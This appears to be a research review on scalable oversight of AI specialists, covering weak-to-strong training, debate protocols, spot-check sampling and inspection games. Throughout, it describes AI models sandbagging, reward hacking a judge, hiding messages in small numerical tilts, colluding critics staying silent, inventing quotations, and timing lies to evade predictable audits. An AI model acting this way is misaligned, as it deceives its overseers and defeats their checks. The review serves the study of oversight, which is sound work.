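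When a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between its teacher's performance and what it could achieve when trained on correct answers. Students usually recovered only about a tenth when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Burns and colleagues then rewarded the student for keeping its own confident answers even when they contradicted the teacher's. On language tasks with the widest gap between teacher and student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

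Later work has raised the scores. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, improved both the labels and the questions, and some of their models recovered the whole gap on mathematics. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. In five days, the copies recovered 0.97 of the gap between two small models on a chat task, whereas human researchers had recovered 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the copies' best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. One of the AI-designed methods brought no significant improvement when tried on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.

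### Why a good student does not prove a good supervisor

A high score doesn't show that the teacher can recognise the student's errors. The teacher's labels mainly indicate what the task is, and the student then draws on what it already knows. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains in this way how a 60% accurate student can learn from a 70% accurate teacher and reach 75%, since each knows things that the other doesn't. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a bound from earlier theoretical work:

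student's error ≤ teacher's error − (disagreement − ε)

When the correction term ε is small, the student's guaranteed improvement depends on how far the student departs from the teacher's labels. The student improves by overriding the teacher's mistakes, which doesn't require the teacher to detect any of the student's errors. In Anthropic's experiment, one AI researcher skipped the teacher entirely. It had found that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, so it told the student to choose that answer. The human researchers disqualified the entry.

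A rare, deliberate error also barely changes the measure. A legal model that could label every contract correctly but mislabelled only the $2 million one would still recover 0.99 of the gap between the orchestrator's 70% accuracy and the legal model's ceiling of 100%. An orchestrator also couldn't calculate this score without already having the correct labels.

Some recent work addresses errors that the supervisor can't see. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) introduces a measure of "blind-spot deception", where the strong model is confidently wrong and the weak one is uncertain. This can include honest mistakes. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) lets the strong model decide when it needs the weak model's labels, but warns that deception could make this unreliable.

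*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* studies models that underperform on purpose. It finds that training with a weak supervisor can restore their performance if the training combines imitation of examples with rewards. According to a summary from MATS, a research training programme, this works only if the model can't tell training from real use.

An orchestrator can also criticise an answer without deciding whether it is right. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model revises its answer using a weak model's comments. This improved the answers without requiring the weak model to solve the task itself. Such criticism could help a faulty specialist that overlooked an annex, but an adversarial specialist could ignore it or fix only harmless errors.

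### What happens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight depends on the gap in ability. They treat it as a game between an overseer and an opponent that is trying to get past it, and give each side an Elo rating, as in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

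An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues rated models separately for each role in each game, then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by a public chatbot ranking. The table shows their estimates of how often oversight succeeds when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability.

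| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Judge a debate | 51.7% |
| Find the hidden traitor in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Spot a backdoor planted in code | 10.0% |
| Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses wins half of all debates, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. The estimates also allow for intermediate overseers, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so three independent steps that each work 80% of the time will all succeed only 51% of the time.

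The backdoor game most resembles an orchestrator reviewing one specialist's work. General ability helped the attackers more than the reviewers. But in the games Engels and colleagues ran, even the strongest attackers beat the weakest reviewers only about half the time. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot. The 10% estimate therefore seems to depend heavily on extending the fitted trends.

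In most of the debate tests, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. An experiment could separate knowledge from skill at judging by making the questions harder as the judges improve.

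## Does it help to have a second specialist argue against the first?

A judge that knows less than a specialist struggles to find the specialist's mistakes. A second specialist could look for them, leaving the judge to settle only the point in dispute. In theory, this lets the judge check even a very long computation with little work, as long as the second specialist can find the mistakes and has a reason to report them. In experiments from 2026, a critic helped some judges considerably and others not at all.

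### The cross-examination proof

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a method of AI oversight in 2018. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little of a debate the judge has to read. They represent the work behind an answer as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. The debate has three steps:

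1. The specialist writes down the output of every gate, ending with the answer.
2. The critic accepts this record or points to one gate whose recorded output does not follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads which gate the critic chose, looks up that gate's output and two inputs, and checks whether they fit. If they don't, the critic wins.

Suppose a lease is transferable if two conditions hold. First, the lease has no clause against transfer, or the landlord has consented. Second, the tenant has paid the rent and received no notice of default. One OR gate and two AND gates can compute this. If the lease has such a clause and the landlord has not consented, the OR gate and the final AND gate should both output 0. A specialist that wants to end with 1 could record the OR gate's output as 1, which contradicts the facts, or record it correctly and write 1 for the final gate, which contradicts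 the OR gate's 0. Any record that ends in the wrong answer must contain at least one wrong gate that a critic can point to, while an honest record contains none.

Naming one gate out of s takes log₂ s bits, and the gate's output and inputs take three more:

bits the judge reads ≤ log₂ s + 3

For a circuit with a million gates, log₂ s is just under 20, so the judge reads about 23 bits. Doubling the circuit adds only one bit. The specialist still has to write down a million values, and the critic has to search them.

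If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, and choosing at random which bits to read lowers that minimum by at most about three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that for every problem a debate of practical length can decide, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only in proportion to log n. Their figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input is the minimum. If checking the debate took a circuit with n² gates, the formula would give 43 bits for the same input.

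### What the proof takes for granted

The debaters in this proof have unlimited computing power, so the critic always finds a wrong gate if there is one. The proof also requires at least one debater to argue for the truth. If both debaters prefer the wrong answer, the critic accepts the false record and the judge has nothing to check.

The judge must also get the disputed step right, which is trivial when the step is a logic gate. In a dispute over a lease, however, the last step might be whether the word "assign" covers a change in who owns the tenant company, and the orchestrator could easily get that wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for such mistakes by basing its guarantees on two error rates per round: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the human carries out the check incorrectly.

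A low average error rate may not make the judge reliable, because the critic chooses which step the judge sees. If the judge would get one step in 10,000 wrong, a record of a million steps contains about 100 such steps. A dishonest critic that knows the judge's weaknesses needs only one of those steps to get a wrong verdict.

Finally, everyone has to agree on the circuit, meaning how the individual facts combine into an answer. Lawyers often disagree about that too.

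### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Writing out an argument with a million steps is impractical, so many proposals make debate recursive. The specialist splits its claim into a few sub-claims, the critic picks one to dispute, and the specialist splits that one in turn, until the dispute is small enough for the judge to assess. But a critic with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, after it arose in experiments.

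The standard example uses a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest specialist can claim that it is prime, split the possible factors into ranges, and assert that each range contains none. The critic knows that one of these assertions is false but can only guess which. The specialist doesn't know either, so making the argument takes little computation.

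One earlier solution, doubly-efficient debate, requires the specialist to write out the whole argument in a form a person could judge. This gives up the main advantage of recursive debate, which is that the debaters produce only the disputed parts.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 protocol that changes the critic's job instead. The specialist is the prover and the critic is the estimator. The prover splits its claim into sub-claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. The prover earns a reward only if it has the direction right, in proportion to the size of the estimator's error.

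This removes the benefit of hiding a flaw from everyone. Suppose the prover divides the possible factors into 100 ranges, one of which contains a factor, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that one range contains a factor and that each has a 99% chance of being empty. The prover will probably pick an empty range, where the estimate is off by only one percentage point. If it splits that range into 100 smaller ranges, the next error is about a hundredth of a percentage point. The prover has to show where the estimator is wrong, but it can't because the errors are so small.

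The estimator needs little more computing power than the prover, but only if each step has few sub-claims. The computing power it needs grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims at each step, so ten sub-claims multiply it by more than a billion. In a revision dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their main theorem, which had depended on a faulty definition of stability.

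### Why sturdy arguments are easier to check

Stability is the price of this protocol. An estimator can defeat an honest argument by expressing a little doubt about many sub-claims, so the prover needs an argument that survives a little doubt. If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the argument is ρ-stable when:

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose a claim holds if most of 99 studies support it, and the specialist says that 66 do. The claim is false only if at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so ρ is about 4. If the specialist says that only 50 do, a single error overturns the claim, and ρ is 50.

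In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, used the same quantity in a simpler protocol. The specialist splits its claim and says which parts are true. The critic can show that ρ exceeds an agreed limit, in which case the specialist loses at once. Otherwise, it picks a part at random, using probabilities that it calculates from the structure of the argument. It doesn't need to know which part is false. If the specialist is lying, each pick lands on a false part with a probability of at least 1/ρ, and over d levels of splitting the chance is at least:

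1 / ρᵈ

With three levels and a ρ of 4, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. About 190 runs would catch it 95% of the time, and each run needs at most one human judgement. If every claim had 99 parts, checking everything would take 970,299 judgements. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it relies only on the human's answers to questions and cannot use knowledge of how the human decides.

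Li and colleagues' guarantee also suits the contract example better because it holds for each question separately. The prover-estimator guarantee holds on average across questions, so it could still hold if a specialist lied about one contract in 400. In Li and colleagues' setup, each side also does best by being honest, whatever the other does.

The claim that a lease is "transferable" is fragile. If the lease has 50 clauses, all 50 must be harmless, so ρ is 50, and a limit of 10 would reject the label even when it is true. "Not transferable" can rest on one harmful clause, which gives a ρ of 1. These protocols therefore work best on the label that was already easier to check. The specialist could sometimes find a less fragile argument for "transferable", such as written consent from the landlord that settles the matter whatever the clauses say.

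### Winning honestly while steering the judge

A debate can reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give the example of a debater that must show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can do this truthfully but choose evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, even though the judge is only deciding whether the bridge is safe. Similarly, a specialist could prove that a lease is not transferable by citing the clauses that make the landlord look most hostile, and so discourage the business from asking for consent.

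Holland and colleagues analyse a version of doubly-efficient debate in which the specialist reports a probability at each step and the critic can challenge any report that looks wrong. To send a hidden message, the specialist adds a small tilt, Δ, to every report, up or down depending on the message. A small enough tilt barely affects the specialist's chance of winning, because no single report is wrong enough to challenge. But the information conveyed by the tilts grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of rounds, until the message is complete.

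Their partial remedy lets the critic challenge the average error over a run of recent reports. Averaging cancels most of the random error but leaves a steady tilt, so a window four times as long can expose a tilt half as large, though the judge has to do more work to check it. The remedy catches only steady tilts in numerical reports, and would not stop a specialist from choosing its evidence selectively. If the orchestrator needs only a label, it could have a separate judge read the debate and return only that label, though a tilt could still influence that judge.

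### One critique and five pairs of models

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. Debate often beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a story the judge had not seen, but much of the benefit disappeared when the judge could read the story too. An orchestrator reading a lease is closer to the second case, because it has the text but lacks the expertise.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested that case on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. In debates, a second copy of that model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition, open consultancy, used the same specialist without a critic.

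The judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything gets no credit for recognising wrong solutions, so macro-F1 penalises blanket deference more than plain accuracy would. The table also shows, based on a review of transcripts, how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

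| Specialist and judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

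With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points. The two small differences at the bottom could easily be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critique as a claim to check. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critique. Since both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone.

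In the successful pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. A second specialist arguing independently for its own solution did not produce the same benefit on the programming problems. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing, and judges that saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. An orchestrator could therefore get most of the benefit by asking for one critique.

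The successful judges also ended up within three points of the critic's own score, so on average an orchestrator might have done about as well by adopting the critic's verdict without reading the argument. Checking the critique matters more if the critic might be dishonest, but Elasky and colleagues did not test dishonest critics. Their critics mostly erred by endorsing wrong solutions and seldom invented objections.

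A critic weaker than the specialist can still help if the specialist uses the criticism. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, a weaker model's comments raised a stronger model's success rate from 71.7% to 75.0% in one test. Poor comments helped less, and with 16 attempts per problem, the model scored slightly lower with the worst comments than with no critic.

### People and models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked whether debate can correct a judge who starts with a false belief. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and recruited 507 people across all their experiments. About half held the wrong general view of their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, each arguing for one of the two statements.

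Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy test, where a single model defended an assigned statement, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. The improvement from debate is encouraging, but the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished not far above it. In a larger pool that included group discussions, judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, though this covered only about 28% of judgements. A business could use these confidence scores to decide which disputes to send to its lawyer.

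Results for model judges varied widely. The table shows those without an artificially planted belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. Most of these models probably had the information already, so debate could add little. Gemma, a very small model, may have been unable to evaluate arguments from a much stronger one. An orchestrator that reads leases with 70% accuracy has plenty of room to improve, but it could have the same problem as Gemma, so a developer should test it before relying on debate.

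In an earlier paper by the same group, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models, now old, debated 145 questions of opinion before a model judge. They won more often when defending views they had consistently expressed beforehand. This supports debate's central assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but it doesn't help against a specialist that sincerely misreads the law. But another model rated their arguments as better when they argued against their own views. The debater who spoke second also had a significant advantage, so an orchestrator should collect both sides' statements before showing either side the other's.

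### What happens when debaters train to win

The debaters in those experiments had no training in debate. Training could make a critic more useful, or just better at exploiting the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied this with mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model trains on rewards from an AI judge. Reward hacking means earning those rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

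In one experiment, a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. When the model trained without a critic, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert text that imitated the judge or an opponent. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text.

In debate training, the same model also played a critic, which earned whatever share of the judge's votes the solution failed to win. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model kept its accuracy near the peak. The peak itself was only slightly higher:

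| Training reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because a developer without correct answers would not know when to stop training.

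The gains depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and won on almost all problems because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle mistakes.

Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded it more when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. With a deliberately weakened judge, critics invented quotations and falsely accused the specialist of misreading the question. Letting the specialist respond made this judge more reliable, though it had not helped the stronger judge. This may explain why Elasky and colleagues, whose critics were not trained this way, found rebuttals useless.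 An orchestrator should probably let the specialist reply if the critic has learned to win arguments.

Kenton and colleagues report that similar work by Wells and others in 2026 produced more accurate specialists but also critics that increasingly fooled the judge. They say a key difference is that the model in that study could already solve most of its easier problems before debate training. They think this is why Wells and others weakened the model by shortening its reasoning. Neither study shows what would happen in law, where a judge can't compare an argument with a definite numerical answer.

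### Advisers with something to gain

Economists have long studied what happens when a decision-maker hears from several advisers who each want a particular outcome. Three well-known results make different assumptions about what the advisers can lie about and how far their interests conflict.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts consider advisers who can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Suppose the seller of the business wants a lease to be transferable and the landlord does not. Whichever side the truth favours has a reason to produce the evidence, so even a naive judge can reach the right decision. This works only if, for every wrong decision, some adviser would prefer the right one and can prove it.

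The critics that invented quotations broke the rule against forgery. An orchestrator can partly enforce that rule with a text search, rejecting any quotation that does not appear word for word in the lease. The search would not show whether the specialist has interpreted the clause correctly.

*A Model of Expertise* (2001), by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, studies advisers who can say anything, whether or not it is true. Two fully informed advisers take turns recommending a single quantity, such as how much money the business should set aside for disputed leases. If both want the figure too high, consulting both is never better than consulting one of them alone. If one wants it too high and the other too low, consulting both always helps, and allowing a rebuttal can bring out the whole truth. Two legal specialists that charge for every contract they flag are biased in the same direction,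 so the second adds little protection against excessive flagging.

Marco Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) shows that the conflict matters less when a decision has several parts. Suppose the business must decide how much money to set aside and how long to delay the sale. One adviser wants too much money set aside but has no stake in the delay, while another wants too long a delay but has no stake in the money. The business can ask each adviser only about the part in which it has no stake, so neither gains by lying. Battaglini proves that a similar division is usually possible even when the advisers' interests don't separate this neatly, however strong their biases are.

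Krishna and Morgan's model and Battaglini's both assume that the decision-maker knows each adviser's bias and that both advisers know the truth. An orchestrator often knows neither the specialists' biases nor whether they know the truth. But it may know how each specialist earns its fee, which would at least help it avoid choosing two with the same incentive.

### When both debaters are the same model

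In the experiments by Elasky, Carro (2026) and Kenton, the same model played both the specialist and the critic. This is convenient and makes the two sides evenly matched, but they may share blind spots, in which case the critic will endorse the specialist's mistakes.

Suppose a critic reads all 400 contracts and, like the specialist, gets 20 wrong. The business pays its lawyer to settle every disagreement.

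| Critic | Shared mistakes | Disagreements | Lawyer's fees | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes independent mistakes | 1 | 38 | $19,000 | 1 |
| Repeats 15 of the specialist's 20 | 15 | 10 | $5,000 | 15 |

If a developer judges the critics by how often they disagree with the specialist, the second looks better because it costs less and rarely objects. The developer can tell the critics apart only by checking some of the contracts on which the specialist and critic agree.

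Adding more copies of the same model as judges doesn't solve this either. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were no more accurate than panels of three. When the copies discussed a debate, those in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer. In three-member panels, a lone judge with a true general belief abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while one with a false general belief adopted the correct answer 17.7% of the time.

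Panels that mixed different models did better than panels made up of copies of one model. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3% but slightly lowered the accuracy of panels of copies. The mixed judges also had different assigned personalities, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference. In TrustFork, orchestrators responded less to corrections from their own model family, which is another reason to choose a critic from a different family.

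Collusion is a different problem, because a colluding critic detects the mistake but doesn't report it. If two copies of an adversarial model share the goal of getting the $2 million lease mislabelled, the critic only has to stay silent about that label. The copies may not need to communicate, since each can predict the other's likely behaviour. The critic could still report every ordinary mistake, including any that the orchestrator planted to test it.

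Kenton and colleagues' debate training discourages collusion by making one side's gain the other's loss. In one test, the researchers told the specialist to give wrong answers, but training soon taught it to ignore the instruction because correct answers won more often. They call this a relatively mild test, since a learned goal may be harder to remove than an instruction. The training rewards also stop applying once the model is deployed, and two copies of the model with the same goal could then cooperate. A critic from another developer is less likely to have the same goals as the specialist, but the two models could still share an incentive, such as a fee for every approved transfer.

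## How many claims should be spot-checked, and which ones?

A critic can share the specialist's blind spots or goals, so the orchestrator also needs some answers from another source. In a spot check, a reliable checker, such as the business's lawyer, determines whether each claim in a sample is correct, and the orchestrator uses the results to judge the specialist's other claims. A random sample reveals common errors quickly but will probably miss a rare one.

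### The chance of missing every error

Suppose K of N labels are wrong and the lawyer checks n labels picked at random. The first wrong label stays out of the sample with probability (N − n)/N. If it does, the second stays out with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying these gives the chance that the sample misses every error:

P(miss all) = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − K + 1)/(N − K + 1)

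With 400 contracts, 20 wrong labels and 55 checks, this is 345/400 × 344/399 × … × 326/381, or about 4.8%. So 55 checks find at least one error with 95% probability. Fewer errors take many more checks:

| Wrong labels among 400 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Lawyer's fees |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55 | $27,500 |
| 10 | 103 | $51,500 |
| 5 | 180 | $90,000 |
| 2 | 311 | $155,500 |
| 1 | 380 | $190,000 |

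The number of checks needed depends mostly on the share of labels that are wrong. With 4,000 contracts and the same 5% error rate, 58 checks would be enough. Sampling therefore suits large volumes of work with widespread faults. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes sampling to test whether researchers understand the work that AI does for them. If they would fail to explain a quarter of their projects, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure.

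Random sampling will probably miss the error if an adversarial specialist mislabels only the $2 million contract, because 55 random checks include that contract less than 14% of the time. Some proof systems avoid this problem by making one error affect many places, but an error in one ordinary contract label doesn't affect the others.

### What a wrong label proves

An honest specialist also gets about 20 labels wrong, so a sample of 55 will usually contain two or three of its mistakes. An orchestrator that took any error as a sign of bad faith would accuse nearly every honest specialist.

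The agent could instead look for more errors than an honest specialist would be likely to make. A specialist with the expected 20 wrong labels has only a 4% chance of showing six or more in the sample. The chance rises to 48% with 40 wrong labels and 98% with 80. The test therefore reliably catches a specialist with four times the expected number of wrong labels, but it misses one with twice the expected number about half the time. Even a clear excess might be due to carelessness rather than dishonesty.

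Where an error occurs can be better evidence of motive. An honest specialist mislabels the $2 million contract 5% of the time, while an adversary that wants that label wrong mislabels it every time. Finding that label wrong therefore multiplies the odds that the specialist is an adversary by 20. If the orchestrator previously put the probability of an adversary at 5%, it should now put it at about 51%. That is enough to stop using the specialist for large contracts, but it does not prove the specialist is an adversary.

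### Drawing the sample

The specialist should hand over all 400 labels before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise it could take care over only the 55 sampled labels, or correct them once it knows which they are, and the sample wouldn't show how accurate the other 345 are. A single orchestrator can keep a copy of the labels. When work passes through several agents, it may be harder to show who changed what. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026), each agent signs its messages, and the system links them with hashes, short fingerprints that change if the contents do, so an auditor can detect an altered record.

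The orchestrator should also set its rules in advance, or it may find excuses for a specialist it already prefers. *PRIME* (2026) sets the rules for reaching a conclusion before an agent starts checking, so that anyone with the rules and the record of results can verify the conclusion without trusting the agent. The orchestrator's rules should also cover what each claim means. In a small trial described in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), software refuted one reading of an ambiguous claim and proved the other. Similarly, the specialist might call a lease "transferable" because the landlord would surely consent, while the lawyer means that the lease needs no consent.

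The specialist must not be able to predict which labels the lawyer will check. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) recommends randomising the timing and content of audits, because a provider that recognises an auditor can behave well during the audit and misbehave the rest of the time. If the lawyer checked the first 55 contracts in the folder, the specialist could predict this and mislabel the others without being caught.

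The check should also not depend on the specialist. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades an auditor's independence by who controls and pays each party, whether the two share a model or tools, and where the evidence comes from. It grades the evidence by the weakest record the verdict relies on. A lawyer who read only excerpts the specialist chose would score badly on evidence, even if the lawyer was independent in other ways.

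*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated review of research on people working with AI, spot-checks its pipeline of GPT models with an auditing agent that runs on Claude Fable 5.1. The auditor draws random samples of 30 papers and repeats the pipeline's decisions. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about which papers to screen out and 83% of those made after reading the full text. With samples of 30 papers, a 90% result is compatible with true agreement between about 73% and 98%.

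The lawyer should read the most valuable contracts before the orchestrator draws any random sample. At an honest specialist's 5% error rate, the average loss on the $2 million contract is $100,000, which a $500 check prevents. Checking an ordinary contract costs the same but prevents an average loss of only $200, so the main reason to check one is to learn about the others. The random sample is still necessary, because an adversary that expects a check on every contract above some value can lie about contracts just below it.

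A sample is less useful if the checker sometimes misses errors. If the lawyer noticed only 80% of the wrong labels, 55 checks would find at least one of 20 errors about 91% of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a similar case, in which an auditor inspects 8 of 20 controls and recognises a fault 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given fault is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%, rising to 69% over three yearly audits. The book concludes that better detection and better targeting matter more than extra auditors. But in this formula, raising the detection rate by a quarter has the same effect as raising the number of inspections by a quarter, so the book's argument depends on automated checks being nearly free.

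### Letting a cheap check choose where to look

Several recent systems use an unreliable check that takes few resources to decide when to run a reliable one that takes more. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) use the initial check to accept an answer, reject it or send it for the reliable check. On mathematics and step-by-step decision tasks, this was about as reliable as running the reliable check on every answer, and it used much less resources overall. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) extends the approach to a pool of initial checkers that differ in resource use and quality.

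Checking less can improve accuracy, because a fallible check sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), a selective policy checked only 3% of the answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and scored 1.06 percentage points higher than checking them all. On the harder MATH500, it checked 48% and turned right answers into wrong ones 1.0% of the time, compared with 2.2% for checking everything. But letting the model think longer on its first attempt worked about as well on both sets and used fewer tokens, so an orchestrator might do better to request a more careful answer than to check it afterward.

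Repeating checks on one claim has a similar drawback. Suppose the orchestrator accepts a label only if it passes every check, and each check passes a true label 98% of the time and a false one 50% of the time. Five checks let through about 3% of false labels and 90% of true ones. Twenty checks let through almost no false labels, but only 67% of true ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore derives a minimum and a maximum useful length for a review. It also shows that several small checks can work better than one check of the whole claim on the same budget, provided each is easy enough for a person to do correctly.

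Selective checking works best against a faulty specialist, whose mistakes tend to look doubtful. An adversarial specialist would try to make its lie the most convincing answer, and the quick check would then miss it. A developer should therefore keep part of the budget for checking contracts picked at random, regardless of the quick check's results.

### When checking deters lying

Besides finding errors, checks can discourage a specialist from lying at all. Suppose a lie that nobody catches gains the specialist g, one that a check catches costs it L, and honesty earns nothing extra. If the specialist expects a check with probability p, and every check catches the lie, then lying earns on average:

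(1 − p) × g − p × L

Honesty pays better when this is below zero, which means:

p > g / (g + L)

Suppose a false label on the large lease is worth $50,000 to the specialist's operator. If the penalty for being caught is $450,000, a 10% chance of a check is just enough to cancel the expected gain from lying. If the only penalty is $5,000 in lost future fees, the chance has to exceed 91%. The sample of 55 gives each contract about a 14% chance of a check, so it deters lying only if the penalty is more than six times the gain.

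Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent condition for arms control and a simpler one for ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. A passenger caught without a ticket pays the fine instead of the fare, so the gain plus the penalty equals the fine, and the threshold is the fare divided by the fine. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, inspectors would need to check 5% of passengers. Munich's actual figures roughly fitted this rule, so in theory the fines should have covered the cost of the inspectors. But in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half of this cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors in time, and that the inspectors took too little account of when and how often people travelled.

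Avenhaus also points out that checks should be more frequent where there is more to gain from cheating. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, work this out for people who may overstate a claim, such as applicants for benefits. Suppose three kinds of claim pay $1,000, $2,000 and $4,000, and the penalty for a false claim is $10,000. To deter someone entitled to $1,000 from claiming more, the agency must audit 10% of the $2,000 claims and 30% of the $4,000 claims. It doesn't need to audit the $1,000 claims.

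### Why a harsher penalty can fail

An orchestrator that believes its specialist is honest has no reason to keep paying for checks. If it stops, lying becomes profitable again. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse this with a solver that may cheat and an auditor that chooses whether to check. At the point where neither gains by changing its behaviour:

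share of honest answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

If the auditor gains 10 for a catch and loses 1 for an audit and 2 for a false alarm, 75% of answers are honest. A harsher penalty for the solver lets the auditor check less often but does not change that percentage.

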